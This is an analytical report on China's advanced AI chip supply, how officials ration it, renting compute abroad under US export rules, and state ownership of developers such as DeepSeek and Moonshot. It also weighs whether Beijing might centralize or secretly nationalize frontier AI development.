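The scattered machines could still help build a frontier model without joining the main training run. After the initial training, developers improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Producing the attempts is a form of inference, so separate sites can do it and send back only the text. They would need the latest weights periodically, but even 2 terabytes of weights would take less than three minutes to send at 100 gigabits a second. Small centers could also handle users' requests, freeing the large clusters for training, although many of the small centers would need new software first.

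A project could also move the chips to a single site. A hundred thousand H100s fill 12,500 eight-chip servers, which a fleet of trucks could carry there within weeks. The site would need the power, cooling and networking to run them, and the project would have to persuade or force the owners to give up their chips.

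## Who gets China's scarce advanced chips?

A national project would have to persuade or force the chips' owners to cooperate, and these include internet companies, state telecom operators and Huawei. Many of the best chips that Chinese developers use belong to cloud companies in Malaysia and other countries. Officials can ration chips only if they control some step between the factory and the user, and how much they control depends on where the chips come from.

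### From silicon to finished chip

A Huawei Ascend chip contains one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes the dies on silicon wafers. Huawei's 910B has one die, and its successor, the 910C, has two. The chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the dies working.

Estimates of how many advanced-chip wafers China can process differ more than twofold. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports that Chinese factories produce fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips, presumably per month, and aim for 100,000 within one to two years. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, and called that conservative. Idle equipment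 probably doesn't explain the gap, since SMIC as a whole was running at 92.5 percent of capacity in mid-2025, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* (2025).

Estimates of finished chips vary even more. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire 2025) cites a US government forecast of 200,000 Chinese AI chips for 2025, and another of 300,000 to 400,000 from people who knew Huawei's plans. Patel and colleagues estimate Huawei's output that year at 805,000 Ascend chips, including 653,000 910Cs. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100. If a 910B performs half as well as a 910C, these estimates range from about 120,000 to 440,000 H100-equivalents.

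Some of those chips contained TSMC dies. TSMC produced more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei in violation of the export controls, and Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up the stock by mid-2026.

They thought memory would then be the tighter limit. China had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. The Chinese memory maker CXMT might produce 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 more chips.

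Huawei planned for far more than that in 2026. Bloomberg's sources expected 600,000 910Cs, according to MEXC News' *Huawei's aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia's market dominance* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) gives a target of about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, a newer chip. Huawei developed that chip's memory itself, which may be why its plans exceed the forecast.

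But memory was still scarce in September. *Huawei-Aktie* (2026), an article on the German site finanzen.net, reports that Huawei blamed the memory shortage when it raised the guide price of its best chip, the 950DT, by about 60 percent in three months, to around 250,000 yuan ($37,300). Some companies that ordered the chip in October or November will wait until the second half of 2027, according to UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026).

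### Four sources of supply

Chinese developers can also buy foreign chips legally, buy smuggled ones or rent chips abroad. The table lists the best available figure for each source and who chooses the recipients.

| Source | Size | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 120,000 to 440,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 | Huawei, though officials influence its supply of dies |
| Licensed American chips | About 879,000 approved by May 2026; arrivals unknown | Washington, through licenses, and Beijing, through import decisions |
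| Smuggled chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025 | Smugglers and their customers |
| Chips rented abroad | About 24 percent of China's AI compute | Cloud companies, within American rules |

China may have received few of the licensed chips. Huxiu's *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (2026) cites the research firm Bernstein's forecast that Huawei would take over half of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia about 8 percent. Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips that year. If Bernstein's shares refer to revenue, Nvidia's AI chip sales in China would be under $2 billion, or about $2,200 for each approved chip. That is far below the price of an H200, so Bernstein must have expected only a small part of the approved total to arrive. Beijing's own limits on buying Nvidia chips would be one reason.

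### Official priority for Huawei

The most direct evidence that officials ration chip supply is a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report, *America's semiconductor restrictions are biting in China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025). It cites people familiar with the matter who said that the government had begun intervening in how SMIC's output is distributed and was trying to give priority to Huawei. The word "trying" leaves open how far the government succeeded.

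Nikkei Asia's 2026 report supports this account and adds detail. Two people, also unnamed, told the newspaper that central and local governments had helped decide how much production capacity each chip designer received. Huawei had the most support, followed by its competitor Cambricon, Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head, the computer maker Sugon and smaller designers. SMIC and Huawei did not respond to the newspaper's questions. The second report makes the account more credible, although both newspapers may have talked to the same people.

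Patel and colleagues' estimates fit poorly with these reports. They expected SMIC to have more than enough capacity for Ascend dies by the end of 2025. If they were right, officials would have had little need to ration that capacity. Nikkei Asia's lower wafer figure would explain the rationing. But if memory is the tighter limit, extra wafers would only give Huawei dies that it could not turn into finished chips. Nikkei Asia does not describe any official allocation of memory.

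Even if Huawei had effective priority at SMIC, that might not concentrate compute, because Huawei sells most of its chips to others. It could concentrate compute by keeping the chips for its own model team. If it sells them widely, the main losers are rival chip designers, and many AI developers may gain.

### Huawei's customers

Huawei's early customers were largely state firms. By March 2026, most state-owned companies had adopted the 910C, while large private companies still preferred Nvidia because of its software, according to UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片昇騰 950PR 與 CUDA 相容性更高 字節、阿里捧場* (2026). Huawei's newer 950PR works better with programs written for Nvidia's chips, and ByteDance and Alibaba planned to buy it in large numbers. By May, Huawei had orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, Tom's Hardware reports.

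Huawei's 910C chips are spread across many kinds of customers. Customers had installed more than 1,000 910C systems by September, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). 李 (2026) reports in *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”* that the buyers include banks, hospitals, schools and manufacturers as well as internet and telecom companies. Each system has 384 chips, so these customers have about 384,000 in total, many of which will never train a large model.

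Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани* (2026) reports a ranking of the largest buyers of Huawei's Ascend 950 series but does not identify who compiled it. China Mobile is first with 47 billion yuan, followed by ByteDance, China Telecom and DeepSeek. The top three account for 112.8 billion yuan, well above the $12 billion (about 80 billion yuan) that Huawei expected from all its AI chips in 2026. The contracts may include whole systems and deliveries in 2027, which could explain the difference.

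Other figures for the state operators' purchases conflict. CFi.CN's *昇腾超节点放量加速 国产算力从备选变必选* (2026) values two China Mobile purchases, totaling more than 72,600 AI cards, at about 30 billion yuan. Two days earlier, CFi.CN had valued what appear to be the same purchases at 11.7 billion yuan. So the sums are unreliable, but other reports also describe large purchases by all four companies.

Huawei seems to choose among these customers mostly on commercial grounds. iFeng's *有钱也买不到？华为昇腾910C让大厂采购四处托关系* (2026) claims that ByteDance and Alibaba bought up the available 910Cs in August while Tencent and Baidu waited. It also claims that buyers paid in advance and used personal connections, and that some chips resold for over 30 percent above the usual price. The article is commentary with unnamed sources, but Huawei's price increases also suggest a seller's market. Under official quotas, buyers would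 have less reason to bid against one another.

### How much does each company have?

None of these companies publishes a full count of its AI chips, so the table lists the most useful indications of what each owns, rents or has ordered.

| Company | Reported chips, orders or sites | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Second-largest buyer of the Ascend 950; about 100,000 chips from Iluvatar CoreX planned for 2026; about 36,000 Nvidia B200s planned in Malaysia | Its existing stock |
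| Alibaba | American approval for 75,000 chips; plans to buy many 950PRs | The number of its own T-Head chips |
| Tencent | American approval for 150,000 chips; a lease of about 100,000 in Southeast Asia | How many approved chips arrived |
| Huawei | About 81,000 H100-equivalents of capacity at Horinger | How many chips it keeps for its own models |
| China Mobile and China Telecom | More than 72,600 cards for China Mobile; a China Telecom tender worth up to 25.8 billion yuan | Who rents the machines |
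| DeepSeek | At least 160,000 950DTs planned | How many it has received |
| Zhipu | A data center with a planned capacity of about 1 gigawatt, partly running | How many chips are installed |
| Moonshot | Nvidia Blackwell chips rented in Southeast Asia | Any number |

Some of these plans are changing quickly. In June, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance would buy at least 50,000 chips from Iluvatar. By September, the planned deliveries for 2026 had doubled.

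DeepSeek's reported order for 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips may take more than a year to fill, because Huawei has other customers to supply. UDN's *DeepSeek傳採購16萬顆華為昇騰950DT 劍指AI推理算力* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, adds that DeepSeek wants the chips mainly for inference. By peak 8-bit speed, the order would equal about 80,000 H100s. The equivalent may be higher for inference, since DeepSeek's own results put the 950DT slightly ahead of Nvidia's H200 on that task.

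Capital spending is a better guide to the whole industry's limits than to one company's share of chips. McGuire reports that in late 2025 American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as Chinese cloud companies were. But this spending also covers buildings, and a company that rents its chips may record the rent as a running cost.

The largest developer's share of Chinese compute can still be estimated at 15 to 35 percent. Dean's estimates imply that the four big internet companies held an average of 16 percent each at the end of 2024, so the largest had at least that much. If it had as much as the other three combined, it had 32 percent. The range is slightly wider to allow for some change since then. The largest is probably ByteDance, which occupies about a fifth of the country's data-center capacity.

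If China Telecom spent the full 25.8 billion yuan of its tender, ByteDance's recent Ascend orders would equal roughly 8 to 25 percent of the growth in China's official total of AI compute in the first nine months of 2026. On that assumption, the ranking of Ascend buyers leaves about 40 billion yuan for ByteDance, enough to buy 160,000 950DT chips or 500,000 950PR chips. That is equivalent to 80,000 to 250,000 H100s, while the official total grew by the equivalent of about 1 million. ByteDance's Iluvatar and Malaysian chips would increase its share, but not to near half.

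At *g* = 5, the pooling formula gives about 10 months if the largest developer starts with 15 percent of the compute and 4 months if it starts with 35 percent.

### Renting chips abroad

Private developers have avoided dependence on Huawei and on officials mainly by renting computing capacity abroad. According to Huxiu, the American company Oracle will provide Tencent with about 100,000 advanced chips at several Southeast Asian data centers, in a five-year deal worth about $7 billion. ByteDance has rented data-center space in Malaysia since 2022 and planned to add the 36,000 B200s through a Singapore company, Aolani. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits, so that deal would provide as much compute as Huawei's Horinger site.

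These arrangements grew out of a gap in the American rules. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not specify whether it covered renting out the chips' computing time. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that the controls did not cover providing computational capacity. The department now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered these rentals, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

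The November 2026 rule applies once a data center provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals only about 750 H100s, so ByteDance's planned Aolani cluster would exceed the limit more than a hundredfold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that companies cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a workload among linked data centers. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, so it may not cover some of ByteDance's machines.

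The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American companies. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners in late November to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Some banks stopped providing about $500 million in credit for the Aolani project, which ByteDance may drop. The halt could be temporary. The 90-day deadline for existing data centers falls around February 17, 2027, and it is too early to know how many will get a license.

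Losing these rentals would hurt frontier training most, because much of that training runs on them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects the rule to hurt Chinese AI in the short term and speed up work on domestic alternatives, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*.

### Designing their own

Alibaba and Baidu also develop their own chips, so they do not have to rely on Huawei, but they still depend on the factories that make the chips. Officials reportedly allocate the production capacity that Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, needs. Nikkei Asia places T-Head third in official support, behind Huawei and Cambricon.

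Foreign factories are a poor alternative. American rules presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule leaves factories fewer ways to do that. A company that designs its own chips to avoid the allocation of finished chips may therefore become more exposed to the allocation of Chinese factory capacity.

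### What the shortage has done to developers

The best-known effect is a delay at DeepSeek. Wei and colleagues report, again from unnamed sources, that a chip shortage made the company postpone a model in 2025. Patel and colleagues attribute the delay to the use of Huawei chips in training. Both could be true if DeepSeek tried Huawei's chips because it had too few of Nvidia's, but under the second explanation, software and reliability were also problems, not just the number of chips. According to McGuire, DeepSeek said in December 2025 that access to compute was its biggest constraint.

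Developers also struggle to serve their finished models. DeepSeek said in 2026 that a lack of high-end compute severely limited how many requests its Pro service could handle, and that it would cut the price sharply once Huawei's new systems arrived in large numbers. Zhipu temporarily ran out of compute when demand jumped after it released GLM-5.

The chip shortage has not limited the training of large models to a single developer. The food-delivery company Meituan reports that it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with more than a trillion weights, from scratch on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. The field has still narrowed, and Graylin and colleagues describe a steep fall from the more than 100 models on display at the Shanghai conference in 2025. They link the fall to weak revenue and competition from open models, so the chip shortage may not be the cause.

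### Rationing without concentration

If the Journal's and Nikkei Asia's sources are right, officials ration production capacity among chip designers. Beijing also rations H200 imports if its case-by-case controls block sales that Washington has approved. But the evidence suggests that Huawei sells its finished chips in the ordinary way, with high prices and long queues. China's compute is not concentrated in one developer either, since even the upper end of the range for the largest developer's share is well below half.

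The state operators could change that without seizing any chips. In the ranking of Ascend 950 buyers, China Mobile and China Telecom together account for 58 to 71 percent of the top three's purchases. A developer that loses its machines in Malaysia and has to wait a year for Huawei's chips may need to rent from one of these two government-controlled companies.

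## Is Beijing merging or taking over its AI companies?

The Chinese government is buying stakes in leading AI developers, screening their foreign investors and restricting their staff's travel, but it does not appear to run them. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the start-ups with the best-documented ownership, are raising money separately, releasing rival models and preparing to list on different stock exchanges.

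### The developers and their owners

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Meituan train large models alongside their main businesses. They compete with start-ups including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to *DeepSeek привлекла $15 млрд на фоне ограничений США на использование её ИИ* (2026).

Several of these companies publish their models' weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and is reportedly the largest open-weight model. DeepSeek publishes weights too, and Alibaba said in 2025 that it wanted its Qwen model to become an open "Android for the AI era". Anyone can download these models, so a government that wanted the best Chinese model for itself would have to stop companies from publishing their weights.

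DeepSeek's founder, the hedge-fund investor Liang Wenfeng, refused outside money for years, but the company then raised two very large rounds within five months. The table draws on registry records and press reports in 郑 (2026) and *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, and on figures from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as relayed by iFeng.

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
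|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| Largest investors | Liang, 20 billion; Tencent, 10 billion; the battery maker CATL, 5 billion | Tencent and CATL, 10 billion each |
| Share from state investors | 2% | 27% |
| Votes for outside investors | Only the national AI fund | None |

State investors supplied a much larger share of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round than in its first, but they got only a small stake in the company. They contributed about 28 billion yuan, a little under 5 percent of DeepSeek's new valuation of 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion).

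It bought even less control, because the new investors' money went into a partnership that owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek and is managed by a company in which Liang holds 99 percent. Liang had about 81.6 percent of DeepSeek after the first round. If he bought none of the new shares, his stake fell to about 67 percent, and he probably still controls about 85 percent of the votes. The national AI fund apparently has votes from the first round, but its investment of about 1 billion yuan bought only about 0.3 percent. However, a registry record would not reveal a side agreement that gave the fund a veto.

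DeepSeek also seems to have dictated the terms. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that investors received limited information and had almost no room to negotiate, and that some state investors stayed out because they did not accept the structure. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang repeatedly told investors he was committed to pursuing AGI. A government taking over the company would hardly have let him deny state funds voting rights.

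Who DeepSeek's shareholders are may matter more than how they vote. The second round brought in the chipmaker SMIC, the memory maker CXMT, and China Mobile and China Telecom, which run data centers. If these companies favored DeepSeek over its rivals, compute could become concentrated without a takeover. But they may just want a share in a valuable company. The two data center operators in particular have a reason to keep serving DeepSeek's rivals, because they earn money by renting machines to many customers.

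Moonshot's ownership is also mixed. Its backers include Alibaba and Tencent, and it raised over $2 billion in May 2026 from Meituan, China Mobile and a private equity firm, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* reports that its last private round valued it at about $50 billion. China Mobile therefore owns shares in both DeepSeek and Moonshot. This would help a government that wanted to merge them, but investors also back rival companies when they can't tell which will win.

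State money is also spreading across the industry. *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026) cites figures from the data firm PitchBook showing that Chinese AI deals with state-linked investors rose from fewer than 10 a year before 2018 to more than 140 in 2025. Funding that many deals keeps competitors in business. A government intent on a single project would more likely fund one company and let the others run short of money.

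### Control over people and foreign money

Officials have begun to apply to private AI companies some controls they long reserved for state firms and nuclear scientists. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that some staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad. Officials choose these people by their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. By September, some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. Both are Bloomberg reports with unnamed sources. A public rule in force since September 15 also allows exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs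 to protect 'national security'* (2026).

These rules restrict where researchers can travel and leave them free to choose their employer. But a government that wanted to staff a national laboratory would need a list of the most important researchers.

Beijing has been equally strict about foreign money. It ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. Since April 2026, strategically important AI companies have reportedly needed approval before accepting American investment. Moonshot had to move its legal home from an offshore jurisdiction to China before it could file for its Hong Kong listing.

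All of this would make a later takeover easier, because Beijing has more power over a company that is registered in China and has mostly Chinese shareholders. But a government that only wanted to keep Chinese technology out of American hands would do the same things.

### The case that centralization is under way

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang heads both the Central Science and Technology Commission and the semiconductor group that approves mergers, so Beijing has a way to consolidate its AI companies. But it has not merged Liang Wenfeng's DeepSeek with Yang Zhilin's Moonshot. Both companies were founded in 2023, the year the Party created the commission, and they have since grown into rivals that investors value at about $92 billion and $50 billion, respectively.

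In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) calls AGI a "top-priority project" in an increasingly centralized planning system. Under what the Party calls the "new national system", the state builds compute centers, funds research and sets standards for evaluating models, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale. In his view, frontier research and wide adoption reinforce each other.

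Johnson's documents are good evidence of what the leadership wants, but they contain little about who controls private developers. Some of them suggest that Beijing isn't pursuing a single project. A footnote quotes the official account of Xi's April 2025 Politburo session, which calls for an innovation system "led by enterprises". Johnson also mentions that the investment firm Shanda hired a Tsinghua professor to build an AGI company that would compete with DeepSeek. He takes this as a sign that private capital follows Party priorities. He may be right, but the new company would also add a competitor to the industry.

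The state does have its own AGI laboratories. One of them, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), was founded in 2020 and has backing from the city government and two ministries. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, a former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, wants to build agents that learn by acting in realistic environments. His slogan is "small data, big tasks", which suggests an approach that needs fewer chips than large language models do. If so, it would make little sense to send most of the country's compute to BIGAI.

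CSET describes a second group of state researchers in Wuhan, where the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation works with Huawei and a local development zone. The third version of their model, Zidong Taichu, had a claimed 100 billion weights. Kimi K3 has 28 times as many. The Wuhan center that hosts Zidong Taichu had 400 petaflops in September 2024, equivalent to about 400 H100s if the figure is for 16-bit precision. DeepSeek's planned order of Huawei chips is equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. All of Wuhan expected to have 30,000 petaflops in 2025, but this was spread over several networks and shared among uses ranging from gene sequencing to defense research.

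BIGAI and the Wuhan institutes show that the government is willing to run AGI research itself, but so far it has done so alongside the private developers and on a much smaller scale.

### The case for steering

The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025, calls for AI in science, industry, consumer products and public administration, with goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. A national project would compete with that work for chips. The plan doesn't rule out a single developer, since every factory in China could in principle use the same model. But factories and hospitals need different products, and companies that compete for their business have a reason to supply them.

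Local governments also want AI companies of their own. Inner Mongolia's first AGI competition, in Ulanqab in 2023, drew more than 120 companies. A national competition in Anhui attracted over 300 teams and offered subsidies that could reach millions of dollars to winners that moved to the province. Shanghai chose five branches of AGI to support in 2025. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and Moonshot in Beijing, so if they merged, one of those cities might lose its most prominent AI company, and local officials would have reason to resist.

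*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 Cairo Review essay, argues that Beijing will prefer "state steering" to seizure. The state can already influence developers through procurement, model registration, data rules, compute and partnerships with state companies, so it has less need to own them. Taking them over could also do damage, because a nationalized lab that lost its best researchers or answered mainly to bureaucrats might fall behind even with privileged access to compute.

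If pooling chips gains about 8 months, as in the earlier example, a takeover that set research back by 8 months would cancel the gain. This could happen if a few dozen senior researchers left and the rest spent half a year moving to a new site.

However, Beijing has already accepted some harm to recruitment for the sake of security. The travel limits may lead ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers, according to the Bloomberg reports, but officials still extended the limits to families. The fear of losing talent probably makes Beijing reluctant to take over a company in ordinary times, but it would matter less in an emergency.

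### Five conditions for a takeover

The Cairo Review essay lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures. The table compares each with events up to late November 2026.

| Condition | Closest event | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| One developer becomes indispensable but resists state guidance | DeepSeek denies votes to most state investors | No public sign of resistance to policy |
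| A model causes a serious safety or political incident | The internet regulator investigates DeepSeek and Moonshot over user data | Only in a mild form |
| War, an acute crisis, or sanctions that threaten compute | The American rule on rented compute | Partly |
| American developers reach a dangerous capability while China depends on private firms that don't share the state's aims | Anthropic withholds its Mythos model from general release | The American half, arguably |
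| Beijing loses control over compute | Leading developers train models abroad | To a large extent |

The first condition requires a conflict over something the state badly wants. In the United States, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the essay, there is no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in military work, so they have had fewer occasions to clash with the state in this way.

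China began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot after Anthropic alleged that they had sent sensitive user data to its Claude models, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds that Alibaba, which Anthropic accused of a larger campaign, is not the focus. The alleged leak is far less serious than a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and the response was moderate. Both companies completed their funding rounds afterwards, and DeepSeek's new shareholders include state companies.

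The third condition could become more pressing if Chinese developers lose much of their rented compute after the American licensing deadline in February 2027.

The essay describes the fourth condition as perhaps the most important, and it is the hardest to judge. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected companies and organizations because it can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and press reports say the US National Security Agency has used it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Beijing may already see this as a dangerous capability in American hands. China depends on private firms for its best models, and those models in turn depend on American ones. The Standard's *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* relays a report that both start-ups relied heavily on the OpenAI model's outputs for their October releases.

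It is less clear whether these firms' aims differ from the state's. Liang wants AGI, and according to Johnson, the leadership does too. Their aims would diverge if DeepSeek wanted to publish a model that officials wanted to keep secret.

The fifth condition covers foreign shareholders as well as foreign data centers. Beijing has responded to foreign ownership by requiring approvals and undoing one acquisition. Washington has put more pressure than Beijing on the use of foreign data centers. If the American rule pushes Chinese developers back to computers in China, it will remove one of the essay's reasons for a takeover, but it will also make domestic chips scarcer.

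According to the essay, even if these conditions were met, Beijing would probably start with measures short of seizure: tighter licensing, more Party involvement, mandatory government access to models, controlled allocation of compute, partnerships with state companies, limits on overseas access to models, and direct orders. Some of these have arguably begun. China Mobile has invested in both start-ups, and officials reportedly help to allocate factory capacity among chip designers. Beijing still seemed relaxed about overseas access in September, when Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host Kimi on their clouds. An order to end such deals, or to stop publishing weights, would be a better early warning than another state investment.

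### Does formal independence matter?

Skeptics can fairly reply that shareholdings reveal little about who controls a company in China. The Party can summon a founder, stop him from leaving the country or open an investigation, and few founders would refuse an instruction from Xi. A stock-market listing is also weak evidence of independence, since the state controls SMIC and China Mobile, which are both listed.

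All of this is true, but it concerns what Beijing could do. An American president could also use emergency powers against an AI laboratory, and that doesn't make OpenAI a government project. Chinese officials face fewer legal obstacles and could act faster. This should raise the estimated chance of a future takeover, but it is little evidence that one has already happened.

Officials' recent interventions in the companies themselves have mostly been prohibitions. They have barred researchers from traveling without permission, Meta from keeping Manus, and strategic companies from taking American money without approval. A national project would need officials to tell companies what to do, such as ordering Moonshot to hand its chips to DeepSeek or both to train one model together. These orders are harder to enforce than prohibitions because a company can comply slowly or send its weaker staff.

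Companies might also do what they think the Party wants without being told, in which case no order would exist to leak. But a developer that had given up its compute would soon stop releasing competitive models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot both released new ones in October 2026. This evidence is weakened by the fact that developers need less compute if they copy from an American model. If both companies stopped releasing models for a year, a hidden merger would become much more plausible.

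The movement of chips and staff would be a better sign of a merger than shared research. In *AI 2027*, nationalization begins with companies exchanging ideas, but Chinese developers already share many of their ideas by publishing papers and model weights.

### Could a national project be secret?

A secret project would have to hide its chips, electricity use and people. How hard this is depends on the project's size. The table assumes a national stock of 2 million H100-equivalents and power use of about 2.1 kilowatts per chip, the same as at Huawei's Horinger site.

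| H100-equivalents | Share of China's stock | Power | What would most likely reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1% | 42 megawatts | A leak from staff or suppliers |
| 100,000 | 5% | 210 megawatts | A leak, or satellite pictures of cooling equipment |
| 1 million | 50% | 2,100 megawatts | Other developers' loss of chips |

Chips would be the easiest part of a state project to hide. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is more than a million H100-equivalents wide, which is too wide to reveal even a project with 100,000. Large smuggling operations do eventually become public. Mint's *Alice Huang's China links* cites an allegation by The Information that a Chinese company, Shanghai Century Litong, had helped bring about 240,000 Nvidia chips into the country since 2023. The company says it obtained its business resources through compliant channels. If the allegation is correct, much of the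 trade went on for a year or more before the public learned its scale. A state project would probably be more careful than a commercial smuggler.

Electricity is harder to conceal, though 210 megawatts is only about 1 percent of the average power that China's computing centers used in 2025. A large aluminum smelter can use more. Newer Nvidia chips do more work per watt than Huawei's, so a project that used them would need less power. A 2,100-megawatt site would use about as much electricity as the entire planned Ulanqab campus, and analysts would notice it.

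The researchers may be the hardest part of a secret project to hide. A frontier project might need several hundred experienced researchers, and most of China's best ones work at well-known companies. Colleagues, investors and competing recruiters would notice if many of them left at once. The travel limits make their move a little easier to conceal, because a Chinese researcher's absence from foreign conferences is no longer a strong sign of secret work. A project could also recruit young graduates who are unknown outside their universities, but training them would delay the work.

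A secret laboratory with 100,000 H100-equivalents is therefore possible, and outsiders might not learn of it for a year or two. But it would only add one more developer. A secret project with more than half of China's advanced chips is much less likely. It would have to take chips from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, or keep most new chips from reaching these companies, and their customers would notice when services slowed down.

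## Is scarcity the cause, or would Beijing centralize anyway?

Beijing would probably have built a national computing network even if it could buy every chip it wanted. Scarcity explains more of its control over chipmaking, but Beijing's own import limits cause part of that scarcity. Four questions help test whether scarcity is driving centralization: whether the programs came after the American export controls, whether Beijing takes the chips it can get, how it organized earlier technology drives, and whether a country with plenty of chips has also centralized.

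### What came before the controls

The hub plan of May 2021 came 17 months before the controls of October 2022, and the ideas behind it are older. According to the Jamestown Foundation, officials and researchers around the industry ministry were discussing in 2013 how climate and energy should influence where data centers are built. The foundation also links the hubs to a campaign Beijing began in 1999 to develop its western provinces. The agencies behind the 2021 plan, including the National Energy Administration, said the four remote hubs had abundant renewable energy and a suitable climate.

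The October 2022 controls therefore can't have caused the hub program, but earlier American restrictions may have had some influence. Washington put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020. It blacklisted SMIC that December and seven Chinese supercomputing organizations in April 2021, a month before the hub plan, so Chinese planners already had reason to worry about chips. But the plan assigns its remote sites offline analysis and backup storage, which doesn't look like a response to a shortage of AI chips.

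Timing is less useful for explaining Beijing's later measures. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the controls, so the 2023 scheduling plan and everything since could be a response to the chip shortage, the sudden importance of large models, or both.

### The reasons Beijing gives

The action plan of October 8, 2023, came out a year and a day after the controls and does not mention them. In CSET's translation, the ministries discuss energy efficiency, carbon emissions and balance between east and west at length. They also want closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where less than half of the rack space is in use. The controls probably prompted one passage on supply chains, where the ministries ask for "independently controllable" solutions, a common Chinese phrase for technology that foreigners cannot cut off. But the ministries also encourage companies to build computing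 facilities abroad, which would be odd if the government wanted to gather its compute in one place.

Official silence is weak evidence, since ministries may not want to admit that American policy hurts. *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, by the German research institute MERICS, describes several efforts to organize scarce compute for training that grew out of the infrastructure program, partly in response to the controls. One of them, a network run by the state-backed Peng Cheng Lab with Huawei, combines different kinds of chips, which helps developers who can't get the best ones. But the network's usefulness in a shortage doesn't show that scarcity caused the program, which could have begun for other reasons.

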